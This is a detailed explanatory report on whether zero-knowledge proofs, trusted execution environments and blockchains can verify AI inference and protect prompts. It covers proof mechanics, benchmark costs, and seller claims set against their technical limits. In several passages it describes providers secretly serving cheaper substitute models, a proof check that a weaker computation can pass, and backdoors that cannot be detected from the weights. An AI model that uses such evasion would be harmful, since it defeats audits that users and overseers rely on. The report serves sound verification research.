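# Zero-knowledge proofs, trusted execution environments and blockchains for AI security and data privacy: what they can and cannot guarantee

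## What are the three tools, and what are they said to do for AI?

Companies sell zero-knowledge proofs, trusted execution environments and blockchains as ways to use an AI service without having to trust whoever runs it. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a computation produced the claimed result, without revealing the secret inputs. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a running program from the machine's owner. A blockchain is a log that many computers copy and keep in agreement, so that no single computer can rewrite it.

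Most people and firms use AI on somebody else's computers. They send a prompt to a company's servers and get text back. They cannot tell from the text alone which model produced it, who read the prompt along the way, or what the company kept.

It is reasonable to doubt that a provider always runs the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for auditing such services from outside, aimed at a provider that answers only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model and bills for the advertised one. It notes that no single response reveals the substitution. Statistics over many responses might, but honest providers' text also varies because they choose different amounts of randomness and add their own default instructions. Rival tests that made the same allowance for honest settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

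It is much less clear how often providers cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread model substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that customers use when regional restrictions or high prices keep them from the official service. One reseller's "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. These findings cover a grey market and don't establish how often large providers substitute models.

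More parties could probably read a prompt than most users would guess. Encryption protects the prompt while it crosses the network and while it is stored on a disk, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it before the model can work on it. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompt is then readable in the machine's memory by the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and anyone with privileged access. The Canadian AI company Cohere lists several parties in the path of a normal request in its *Security Model*, including the firm that supplies the machines and the software layer that serves the model.

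Contracts mostly determine what happens to the prompt later. Some providers promise zero data retention, meaning they do not store prompts and answers after serving a request, but customers cannot check this from outside. The issue became a public dispute in September 2026. Kerner relays reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its retention policy. He adds that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model with part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

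### The building blocks

A chatbot's model consists of an architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, and weights, the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The provider claims that *y* = *A*(*W*, *x*), where *A* is the architecture, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt and *y* the answer. If the provider published *W*, a user with enough hardware could rerun the model and compare the answers. But few users have the hardware, and a company that makes its money from its weights will not publish them.

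*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic group that studies cryptocurrencies, uses three standard terms for what a user might want. Integrity means that *y* came from running the claimed program on *x*. Confidentiality means that outsiders learn neither *x* nor *y*. Availability means that the service responds when someone tries to use it. The three tools provide different subsets of these properties, using some older cryptography.

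A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, much as a fingerprint identifies a person.

To make a commitment, a company hashes its model's weights together with a random number and publishes the resulting fingerprint. The company cannot later claim to have committed to different weights (a property called binding), and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint (hiding). A commitment does not show whether the weights are any good or whether they are the ones the company advertises.

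Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with the private key and has not changed since. This check does not show whether the message is true.

### What each tool establishes

A classroom example of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green. Anna can see the difference, but Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects that they are the same. He takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, she gets it right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know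 which one is red.

Anna is the prover and Ben the verifier, and their game has the properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover gets it accepted only with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. In the formal version, the verifier could have produced a transcript that looks just like the real one without the prover's help.

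Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out how this carries over to a language model. The provider publishes the architecture and a commitment to the weights, Com(*W*). The user sends *x* and gets back *y* together with a proof. The public statement consists of *A*, *x*, *y* and Com(*W*). The secret behind it, which cryptographers call the witness, is *W* plus whatever opens the commitment. The user's software accepts exactly when there are weights that open the commitment and make the architecture produce *y* from *x*. (Strictly, many possible files share any one short hash, so practical systems aim for a slightly stronger kind of soundness, in which the prover must actually possess such weights.)

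The label "zk" on a product doesn't reliably mean that the product hides anything. Much of the industry wants zero-knowledge proofs because they are short and quick to check. Allen and colleagues give the example of "zkRollups", which compress a batch of blockchain transactions into one proof. The transactions are public, so zkRollups don't use the zero-knowledge property.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to protect a program or virtual machine from the software beneath it. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor can inspect every operating system it runs, and the operating system can inspect every program. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory of the protected program or virtual machine and blocks the layers below from accessing it, which is called isolation.

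Isolation alone is of little use to remote users, who cannot see whether it is switched on. Attestation lets them check. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded code and settings, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If both are correct, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the attested program can read it. Sellers call the combination of isolation and attestation confidential computing.

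The user gets good evidence of which code is running, but someone has to read that code to judge whether it behaves well. Allen and colleagues, for example, imagine a user who sends a medical question over a perfectly private channel to an environment whose code forwards prompts to an insurance company.

Allen and colleagues describe a blockchain as a public bulletin board where people can add messages but cannot remove any. The participating computers agree on the order of new entries, so every reader sees the same settled entries in the same order. In the usual design, each block of entries contains a hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link, and the altered copy would no longer match the others. A valid new entry is eventually added even if some participants want to keep it out. Proofs and TEEs do not guarantee this kind of availability, because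 a provider can always decline to make a proof or switch off the server.

Blockchains are public by default, which is a problem for private data. On those that run programs, every validator (a computer that helps agree on the blockchain's log) repeats every computation, which is impractical for a large model. Products that apply blockchains to AI therefore tend to put a hash on the chain and keep the data and the model elsewhere.

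The table compares the tools with an ordinary hosted service.

| | What stays hidden, and from whom | What nobody can change or fake unnoticed | Who still sees the prompt | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | The prompt, from eavesdroppers on the network | Nothing that the user can check | The provider and whoever controls the machines | The provider's word |
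| Zero-knowledge proof made by the provider | The weights, from the user and any other verifier | The link between the prompt, the committed weights and the answer | The provider | Hard mathematical problems and a correctly built proof system |
| Trusted execution environment | The prompt and answer, and the weights if their owner wishes, from the machine's owner and administrators | The code and settings at start, because the measurement would differ | The program inside, and anyone to whom it passes the prompt | The chip maker, the chip's design, the physical safety of the machine and the code inside |
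| Public blockchain | Nothing, unless the writer posts only a hash or encrypts the entry | The content and order of settled entries | Everyone, if the writer posts the prompt itself | Enough honest participants among those who agree on the log |

The second row is easy to misread. When a provider makes the proof, its weights stay hidden from the user, but the provider still sees the user's prompt because it needs the prompt to run the model. Allen and colleagues state the general rule that a prover must hold the full witness "in the clear", so a proof of this kind cannot serve two parties who each want to keep a secret from the other.

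Marketing encourages this confusion. Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, says in its glossary entry *Zero-Knowledge Machine Learning* that the proofs "keep the input data private". Lagrange (2025), which sells proofs of inference, promises verification that never reveals the input data, although in its own account the verifier uses the model's input and output to check the proof. Lagrange also offers to spread the work of proving over a network of outside machines, which could let more parties see the data, because provers need it in readable form.

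The phrase is accurate when someone runs a model on their own data, on their own machine, and proves the result to a third party, such as a lender who wants a credit score without the bank statements. A chatbot user instead sends their prompt to the company that runs the model. Hiding the prompt from that company takes a different method, such as multi-party computation, in which several parties compute together on data that none of them sees in full. Multi-party computation is slow, and Allen and colleagues cite roughly five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with seven billion weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) proposes a protocol for models whose weights anyone can download.

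### Five kinds of claim

Companies make roughly five kinds of claims about these tools. The claims are worth separating because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Some sellers promise that the advertised model really ran. In a post of 27 May 2025, Lagrange described a future in which users can trust that their chatbots "are running the correct models". A sound proof does support something like this, provided that the commitment is to the right model. Popular explanations go further. Ledger writes that the certificate "contains details such as model size and parameters", and *zkML (Zero-Knowledge Machine Learning)*, a glossary entry that the cryptocurrency data site CoinGecko updated in January 2024, uses almost the same phrase. Gong and colleagues quote both as signs of a widespread belief that a proof certifies how much computing went into an answer, and they show that a nominally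 large model can pass the check while doing only as much computation as a small one. They present the quotations as definitions for language models, and although both entries concern machine learning in general, the misreading is the same.

Another promise is that nobody else can see the data. Cohere launched a confidential version of its hosting service on 16 September 2026. Its *Encrypted Vault Overview* tells customers that their prompts and responses never appear in plaintext, "not even to Cohere or the cloud operator". A separate page, *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, says that the guarantees depend on the correctness of Intel's and Nvidia's hardware.

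Other sellers leave out the conditions, and other publications repeat their stronger claims. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide from the American research organisation, repeats without comment a claim by Vaultody, a firm that stores digital assets, that TEE hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". By contrast, Allen and colleagues write that chip makers design TEEs to resist software attacks, and that in current server chips they gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed and larger protected memory.

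OriginStamp timestamps records on blockchains and sells this as a record that no one can alter. Its founder, Hepp, describes the method in *Closing the AI Agent Accountability Gap with Blockchain* (11 June 2026). When an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as making a payment) records a decision, software hashes the record and writes the hash to the Bitcoin or Ethereum chain. Once the block is confirmed, no one, "not OriginStamp itself", can change it, and editing a single character of the record will be detectable. This seems right for a large public chain, but it covers only what happens after the hashing. If an operator records something false, the false record is permanently timestamped, and an action that was never recorded leaves no trace on the chain.

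Polyhedra says on its *zkML* product page, which has a 2026 copyright notice, that anyone can check a model's outputs "without any trust assumptions". This is close to true of the mathematics. Allen and colleagues write that such proofs rely on cryptographic hardness alone, meaning problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. But users of a working service must also trust whoever translated the model into the form the proof system needs, whoever wrote the checking software, and whoever says which model the commitment stands for.

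TEEs require trust in the chip maker. Allen and colleagues note that the attestation protocol would not stop a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake device. A blockchain shifts trust to the group that agrees on the log, and that group may be smaller than the word "decentralised" suggests. It would be fairer to say that the tools change which parties a user has to trust, and often reduce the number.

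The most ambitious claim is that these tools make the AI itself trustworthy. Hepp claims to offer the foundation that autonomous systems need to be "provably trustworthy", and Polyhedra says that with its product "AI and trust go hand in hand". Allen and colleagues list the blockchain form of this idea among the field's misconceptions. They argue that a blockchain entry stating that a certain model gave a certain answer does not prove that the model ran. Even if a TEE or a proof supplied that evidence, the user would know which model answered but not whether it deserves trust. Even someone who holds the weights has no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training.

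This is somewhat more credible because the people who wrote it had little to gain from playing down the claim. Industry partners fund their institute, and Ari Juels, one of the two editors, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

A company's announcements can give a different impression from its technical notes. When the Israeli startup Attestable introduced itself on 11 August 2026, it said that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the launch, compares this claim with Attestable's technical post, which gives a limit of 16,000 tokens of context and describes the measurements as alpha results. The technical post does not refute the announcement, but a buyer would want to read both.

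### How widely organisations use confidential computing

In July 2025 the market research firm IDC surveyed 600 IT managers in 15 industries about confidential computing. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports that 75% of organisations are "already using" the technology, for AI or for anything else. That figure includes the 18% that have it in production and the 57% that are piloting or testing it. Another 19% planned to deploy it within two years, and 6% had no plans to.

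A random sample of businesses would very likely have given a lower number. Every respondent was involved every week in specifying or developing systems for confidential or regulated data, and their organisations had between 500 and 10,000 employees.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, sponsored the white paper, and the Linux Foundation's press release, *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025), openly describes it as research that the consortium commissioned. IBM's *What is confidential computing?* lists the companies that founded the consortium in 2019, including AMD and Intel, which make the processors, and Google, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM itself, which rent out machines. Articles that repeat a figure often omit such details. VentureBeat, in an article about Nvidia's hardware, credited the 75% to the consortium and IDC but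 didn't mention the make-up of the sample or that the consortium had paid for the study.

In the sponsored survey, 84.5% of respondents named validating attestation chains of trust as a difficulty of adoption, while only 21.3% named slower computing. Attestation gives remote users evidence that a chip's security feature is in place. An organisation that cannot validate this evidence must still trust the provider's assurances, even after buying the hardware.

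The evidence needs to show whether the five kinds of claim hold once their conditions are stated. It also needs to show whether the tools serve purposes that sellers seldom mention. These include letting an outside auditor check a developer's model without taking a copy, and letting governments that distrust each other confirm that both are keeping an agreement about AI. Lagrange's examples are hospitals, banks and chatbots, and Polyhedra's are similar. Attestable may be an exception, because it is betting that governments as well as businesses will want to verify what happens inside powerful AI systems, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

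## How does a zero-knowledge proof show that a model produced an answer, and what does it cost?

Zero-knowledge proofs apply most directly to a provider's promise that it ran the advertised model. The provider has to convince the user that it did billions of multiplications correctly, with weights the user never sees. Checking this must also take the user far less work than running the model.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, multiplies it by grids of weights called matrices, and applies a few functions, such as exponentials, that involve more than addition and multiplication. Both steps need some preparation, after which most proof systems handle them differently.

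### Committing to the weights

The provider first commits to its weights. Proof systems use commitments that the provider can open a little at a time. A plain hash would also fix the file, but a verifier would need the whole file to use it.

The Merkle tree is a common building block. The provider cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes the root. To show later that a piece belongs to the data, it sends the piece and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root.

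*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for openly available models. Before building the tree, the system stretches the weights to twice their length with an error-correcting code. Any two different sets of weights then give encodings that differ in at least half of all positions, and usually in almost all of them, so a cheating provider can't hide a change from a verifier who inspects 153 random positions. This kind of commitment also lets the provider prove the value of a weighted sum of all its weights, with coefficients that the verifier picks, without sending the weights. The later steps rely on this ability.

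### Turning the model into equations

Ordinary AI software computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on different runs, and Solberg points out that one changed token changes every token after it.

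A proof needs a computation with exactly one right result. Designers therefore replace the model with an integer surrogate, a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and specifies every rounding step. For example, a weight of 0.37 might become 37, while the software keeps track of the factor of 100. The surrogate differs slightly from the model that a provider normally serves and is usually a little less accurate.

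The whole numbers then become elements of a finite field. In the simplest case, arithmetic works as on a clock with a prime number *p* of hours, where 0 follows *p* − 1. Every number except 0 has an inverse, so you can divide by it. Sable uses *p* = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, because numbers below it fit in a single machine word and are quick to process.

Clock arithmetic would let a cheating prover replace a value with another that differs by *p*, and the equations would still hold, just as 8 and 1 look the same on a clock with 7 hours. Two older systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, use primes of roughly 255 bits, far larger than any value in the model. Sable's small prime makes the arithmetic faster, but a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, a quarter of *p*. Solberg therefore had to add a proof that each value stays within bounds.

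According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the designer usually expresses the statement to be proved as an arithmetic circuit, a collection of field operations whose outputs must all be zero. If the model computes *c* = *a* × *b* at some step, the circuit requires *c* − *a* × *b* = 0.

Rounding needs an extra check. Suppose the model must divide 1,000 by 256 and round to the nearest whole number, which is 4. The prover supplies a result *q* and a remainder *s*, and the circuit requires 1,000 + 128 = 256*q* + *s*, with *s* between 0 and 255. The correct values are *q* = 4 and *s* = 104. A prover who claimed *q* = 3 would need *s* = 360, which is out of range.

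### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a language model, and there is a surprisingly cheap way to check them. Take these two matrices, written row by row, and a claimed product:

- *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a short list of numbers, *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides of the claim by it.

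- *Br* = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)
- *A*(*Br*) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
- *Cr* = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)

The results match, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would have been (63, 145), and the check would have failed.

The check saves no work for matrices this small. But for two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

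A prover who knew *r* in advance could cheat. The false product [[21, 21], [43, 50]] also gives (63, 143), because the two errors in its first row, +2 and −1, cancel when multiplied by 1 and 2. The verifier must therefore choose *r* at random, after the prover has fixed *C*.

A random *r* rarely misses an error. If a row of *C* contains a wrong entry, the check misses it only when the row's errors, each multiplied by the matching entry of *r*, add up to zero. Pick one entry of *r* that multiplies an error. Whatever the other entries are, exactly one of its *p* possible values makes the total zero, so the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in *p*. With Sable's prime, that would be about one in two billion. To reduce the chance further, Sable draws its random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

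### Sumcheck

In that example the verifier read all of *A*, *B* and *C*. A chatbot user can't do this, because the weights are secret and the intermediate results are enormous. The 1992 sumcheck protocol reduces the check to a single random point in each matrix.

It first turns each matrix into a formula that also has values outside the grid. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The same three matrices become:

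- *A*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k*
- *B*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y*
- *C*(*x*, *y*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*

Setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 gives back the original entries; for instance, *C*(1, 1) is 50. If *C* is the correct product of *A* and *B*, then *C*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, 0) × *B*(0, *y*) + *A*(*x*, 1) × *B*(1, *y*) for all values of *x* and *y*, including those that don't correspond to any row or column.

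Suppose the verifier picks *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. The formula for *C* gives 100, so the prover has to show that *A*(2, *k*) × *B*(*k*, 3), added up over *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, comes to 100. It sends the product as a formula in *k*:

*g*(*k*) = (5 + *k*)(8 + 2*k*) = 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*²

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. This doesn't prove that *g* is the true formula, so the verifier picks another random number, say *k* = 4, where *g* gives 144. Now it needs only one value from each matrix. *A*(2, 4) is 9 and *B*(4, 3) is 16, so their product is 144, which matches *g*(4).

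If the prover had claimed 51 in the last entry of *C*, it would have had to show a sum of 106. The true *g* adds up to 100, so the prover would have had to send a false formula, such as 40 + 24*k* + 2*k*². This formula passes the first test but gives 168 at *k* = 4, where the matrices give 144. Two different quadratic formulas agree in at most two places, so a false one goes undetected with probability at most 2 in *p*.

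In a real model, *k* runs over thousands of positions. The protocol writes *k* in binary and processes one digit per round, which halves the number of remaining terms. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds, and the prover sends one short formula in each round.

At the end, the verifier needs one value from the formula for the weights and one from the formula for the layer's input. The prover opens the first value against the public commitment. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the second value becomes the next claim to prove. Sable works backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier already knows. Peng and colleagues say that many systems for neural networks build on sumcheck because it fits their layered structure in this way.

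### Looking up the other functions

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. A model also uses exponentials, square roots and similar functions, whose values are usually put in a table. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) finds that tables of 65,536 entries change perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.01%. Replacing the functions with simple polynomials more than doubled perplexity. Wang concedes that this comparison was deliberately naive, since systems with carefully tuned polynomials lose between 0.05% and 0.5%.

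The prover then has to show that every value it used appears in the table. Sable does this with a method called LogUp, which turns the question into a sum of fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the computation used 2, 2 and 3. Then for any number α,

1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3)

The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover says it used that entry. The verifier tests the equation at a random α. If the computation had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(α − 5), and no set of counts on the right could produce that term. Real tables hold pairs of inputs and outputs, which the protocol first combines into single numbers using more random values. The same method handles range checks, such as the one on the remainder *s*, with a table of permitted values.

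Clock arithmetic also gives a prover a way to cheat here. If it used the forbidden 5 exactly *p* times, it would add *p* copies of the same fraction, and *p* copies of any number sum to zero. This is a realistic risk in a large model. Sable's proof for a text of 16,384 tokens involves about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*. Solberg splits them into 726 batches, each with fewer than *p* lookups, to prevent this.

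### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has supplied random numbers in a live exchange, just as Ben swapped the balls while Anna waited. That would be awkward for a commercial service, because the provider would have to take part in every check, and an outsider who read the transcript later couldn't tell whether the two sides had agreed on the numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. The prover hashes the public statement together with everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. It can't know the challenge before it has fixed its messages, and changing any message changes all the challenges that follow. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 506,000 challenges. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check at any time. *ZK-DeepSeek*, a provable version of a model from the Chinese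 company DeepSeek, uses the same transform to produce proofs of constant size, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025).

But a prover working alone can retry without the verifier knowing. Anna had a one-in-a-million chance of fooling Ben twenty times in a row, which is low enough when he is watching. A computer that could keep restarting the game would probably succeed after about a million attempts. Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much smaller chance of error. Solberg calculates 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable. Some of that protection comes from a hash puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which positions the verifier will inspect.

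None of these steps hides the weights by itself. Each formula and opened value reveals a little about the secret data it was calculated from, and these leaks add up. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Designers can make such a proof zero-knowledge by mixing in random values that mask each message while keeping the verifier's equations valid.

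### What proofs have cost so far

In January 2023 the startup Modulus Labs published one of the early benchmarks, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023). It compared the time and memory that six existing proof systems needed for multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler than the networks behind chatbots. Modulus Labs used the results to argue for a prover designed for machine learning.

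ZKML (2024) produced a proof for a version of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about an hour. zkLLM, from the same year, used a GPU to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a speed-up of about 185 times over ZKML. Polyhedra's zkPyTorch, also from 2025, is a compiler that translates models written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, into a form that a proof system can use.

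The systems of 2026 divide the work of proving in different ways. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and proving each step separately would take a great deal of computation, so in *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) certify the whole sequence once the answer is complete. NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so that many machines can work at once and an auditor can recheck a single layer. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build a library of provable operations that designers can reassemble for different models. They report smaller proofs that take less computation to check than those of earlier systems.

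FlashProve has produced proofs for by far the largest of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents it as a prototype with possible uses in consumer products, internal security and checks on whether developers are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve hides the weights. Its designers proved that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, but they only tested the program that implements the protocol and did not prove it correct.

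The table lists the published measurements by date. Some of the figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date and system | Model and length of text | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
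| 2024, ZKML | GPT-2, 81.3 million weights | 128 virtual CPUs | 3,652 s | – | – | Song |
| 2024, zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | – | – | Solberg |
| 2024, zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| 2025, zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 101 kB | – | Solberg; size from Wang |
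| 2026, DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | – | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| September 2026, benchmark | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 104 s | – | – | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| October 2026, NanoZK | One layer of a small test model (width 128) | One CPU | 94 s | 5.7 kB | 1.7 s for the attention part | Wang |
| November 2026, FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 s for all 24 | About 18.8 MB per request | – | Solberg |
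| November 2026, Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) | 18.8 s on one CPU core | Solberg |

The table can't be used to rank the systems because they ran on different hardware and prove different amounts of work. Gailly and colleagues write that zkGPT covers a single token in a partial implementation and that zkLLM concentrates on particular components, such as softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They are describing their competitors, but the difference seems important because the proof that took 803 seconds may not cover a complete answer.

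FlashProve's default proof also checks only one token, the one that should follow its 1,024-token input. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. Sable covers every generated token and the stopping rule, though in Solberg's timed runs only the last 16 tokens were generated and the rest were prompt. The computation needed depends almost entirely on the total length of the prompt and reply.

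NanoZK's figures need the most careful reading. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2 Small has a width of 768. For that size, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence. The paper nevertheless compares other systems' times for GPT-2 with two NanoZK figures: 43 seconds, which covers only part of one layer, and the projected 68 seconds for one complete layer.

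*Bits Under ZK-LLM* measured proving times for three sizes of GPT-2 on a single machine, using 32 CPU threads and 16 tokens of text for each. The mean was 104 seconds for the small model, 222 for the medium and 526 for the large. Going from 4 to 32 tokens made proving take only about 1.8 times as long, which suggests that much of the proving time at these lengths is fixed.

Proof size depends heavily on the type of commitment. zkLLM and NanoZK use elliptic curves, which give short proofs, though Wang notes that NanoZK's commitments would not withstand a quantum computer. FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hashes. A hash-based proof has to include many pieces of the committed data for the verifier to inspect, and in Sable these pieces alone take up 76 MiB.

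### Why proving takes so much longer than computing

Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an ordinary installation. Prefill is the stage in which a model reads the prompt before it starts to write. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives almost the same range, 70 to 95.

Such multiples depend on what the proof is compared with. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 50 times as long as the same work takes in Solberg's own software for running the integer surrogate. It takes about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

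Solberg finds that almost all of the prover's work is committing to intermediate values, looking them up and checking the equations between them, with little spent on the matrix products. The prover commits to around 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens. Many of these come from attention, the part of each layer that relates every token to the tokens before it. For every such pair, the prover has to commit to a probability, look it up in a table and check two further terms. A GPU running the model normally would compute the probability and then discard it.

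The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so long texts take disproportionately more computation to prove. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens together, and 398 seconds to prove one text of the same total length. A single text of 32,000 tokens did not fit in the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

Another method needs much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree, then open only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But the user has to accept an empirical assumption about how well the internal values of different models can be told apart, and the provider has to reveal the weights along the path.

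### Which uses are affordable now

Proofs for small models are practical today. A bank that scores loan applications with a modest network could prove each decision, since nobody expects the result within a second. Wang intends NanoZK for this kind of use, including medical, legal and regulatory decisions and after-the-fact audits, and explicitly excludes real-time conversation. Some larger tasks may also be practical to prove. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *zkAgent* that they proved a run of a coding assistant in 100 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

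Proving every answer from a frontier model is not affordable. At the GPU rental price Solberg uses, $2.50 an hour, a Sable proof for one 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A service with a billion such requests a day would spend $64 million a day on proofs, for a model that is probably much smaller than the ones people pay most for. Users would also wait a minute and a half for proof of an answer that took two seconds, then download 141 megabytes to check it. FlashProve's proofs are smaller and cover a far bigger model, but its published tests stop at 1,024 tokens of context, and a long document can be many times longer than that.

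Occasional audits look much better than proving every answer. Suppose a provider secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. If an auditor picks 50 past answers at random and demands a proof for each, the chance that all 50 came from the right model is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Fifty proofs at Sable's price cost $3.20. The alternative statistical tests in *API-TAIL* could not detect that rate of substitution from 200 requests.

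This calculation assumes that an honest provider can always produce the proof, which in Sable's case means serving the integer surrogate to everyone. The provider would also have to do extra computing. On a very small model, Song found that proving an answer took roughly 103 times as much computing as producing it, so proving even 1% of replies would about double the provider's total computing. The provider also has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, because otherwise it could run the advertised model for those requests alone.

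## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

A valid proof shows that committed weights, run through a declared architecture in whole-number arithmetic, produce the answer from the prompt. Customers usually want to know that the service ran the model they paid for and that they can rely on its answer. A proof can be valid even when both claims are false.

### The proved model and the served model

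Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, but the proof usually covers an integer approximation of the model. The two can choose different tokens when the top two candidates have almost equal scores. Suppose the served model gives "large" a score of 12.031 and "big" a score of 12.030, so the user receives "large". A rounding difference of 0.002 is enough to make the integer version choose "big". The provider then can't prove the answer it sent, even though it ran exactly the model it advertised.

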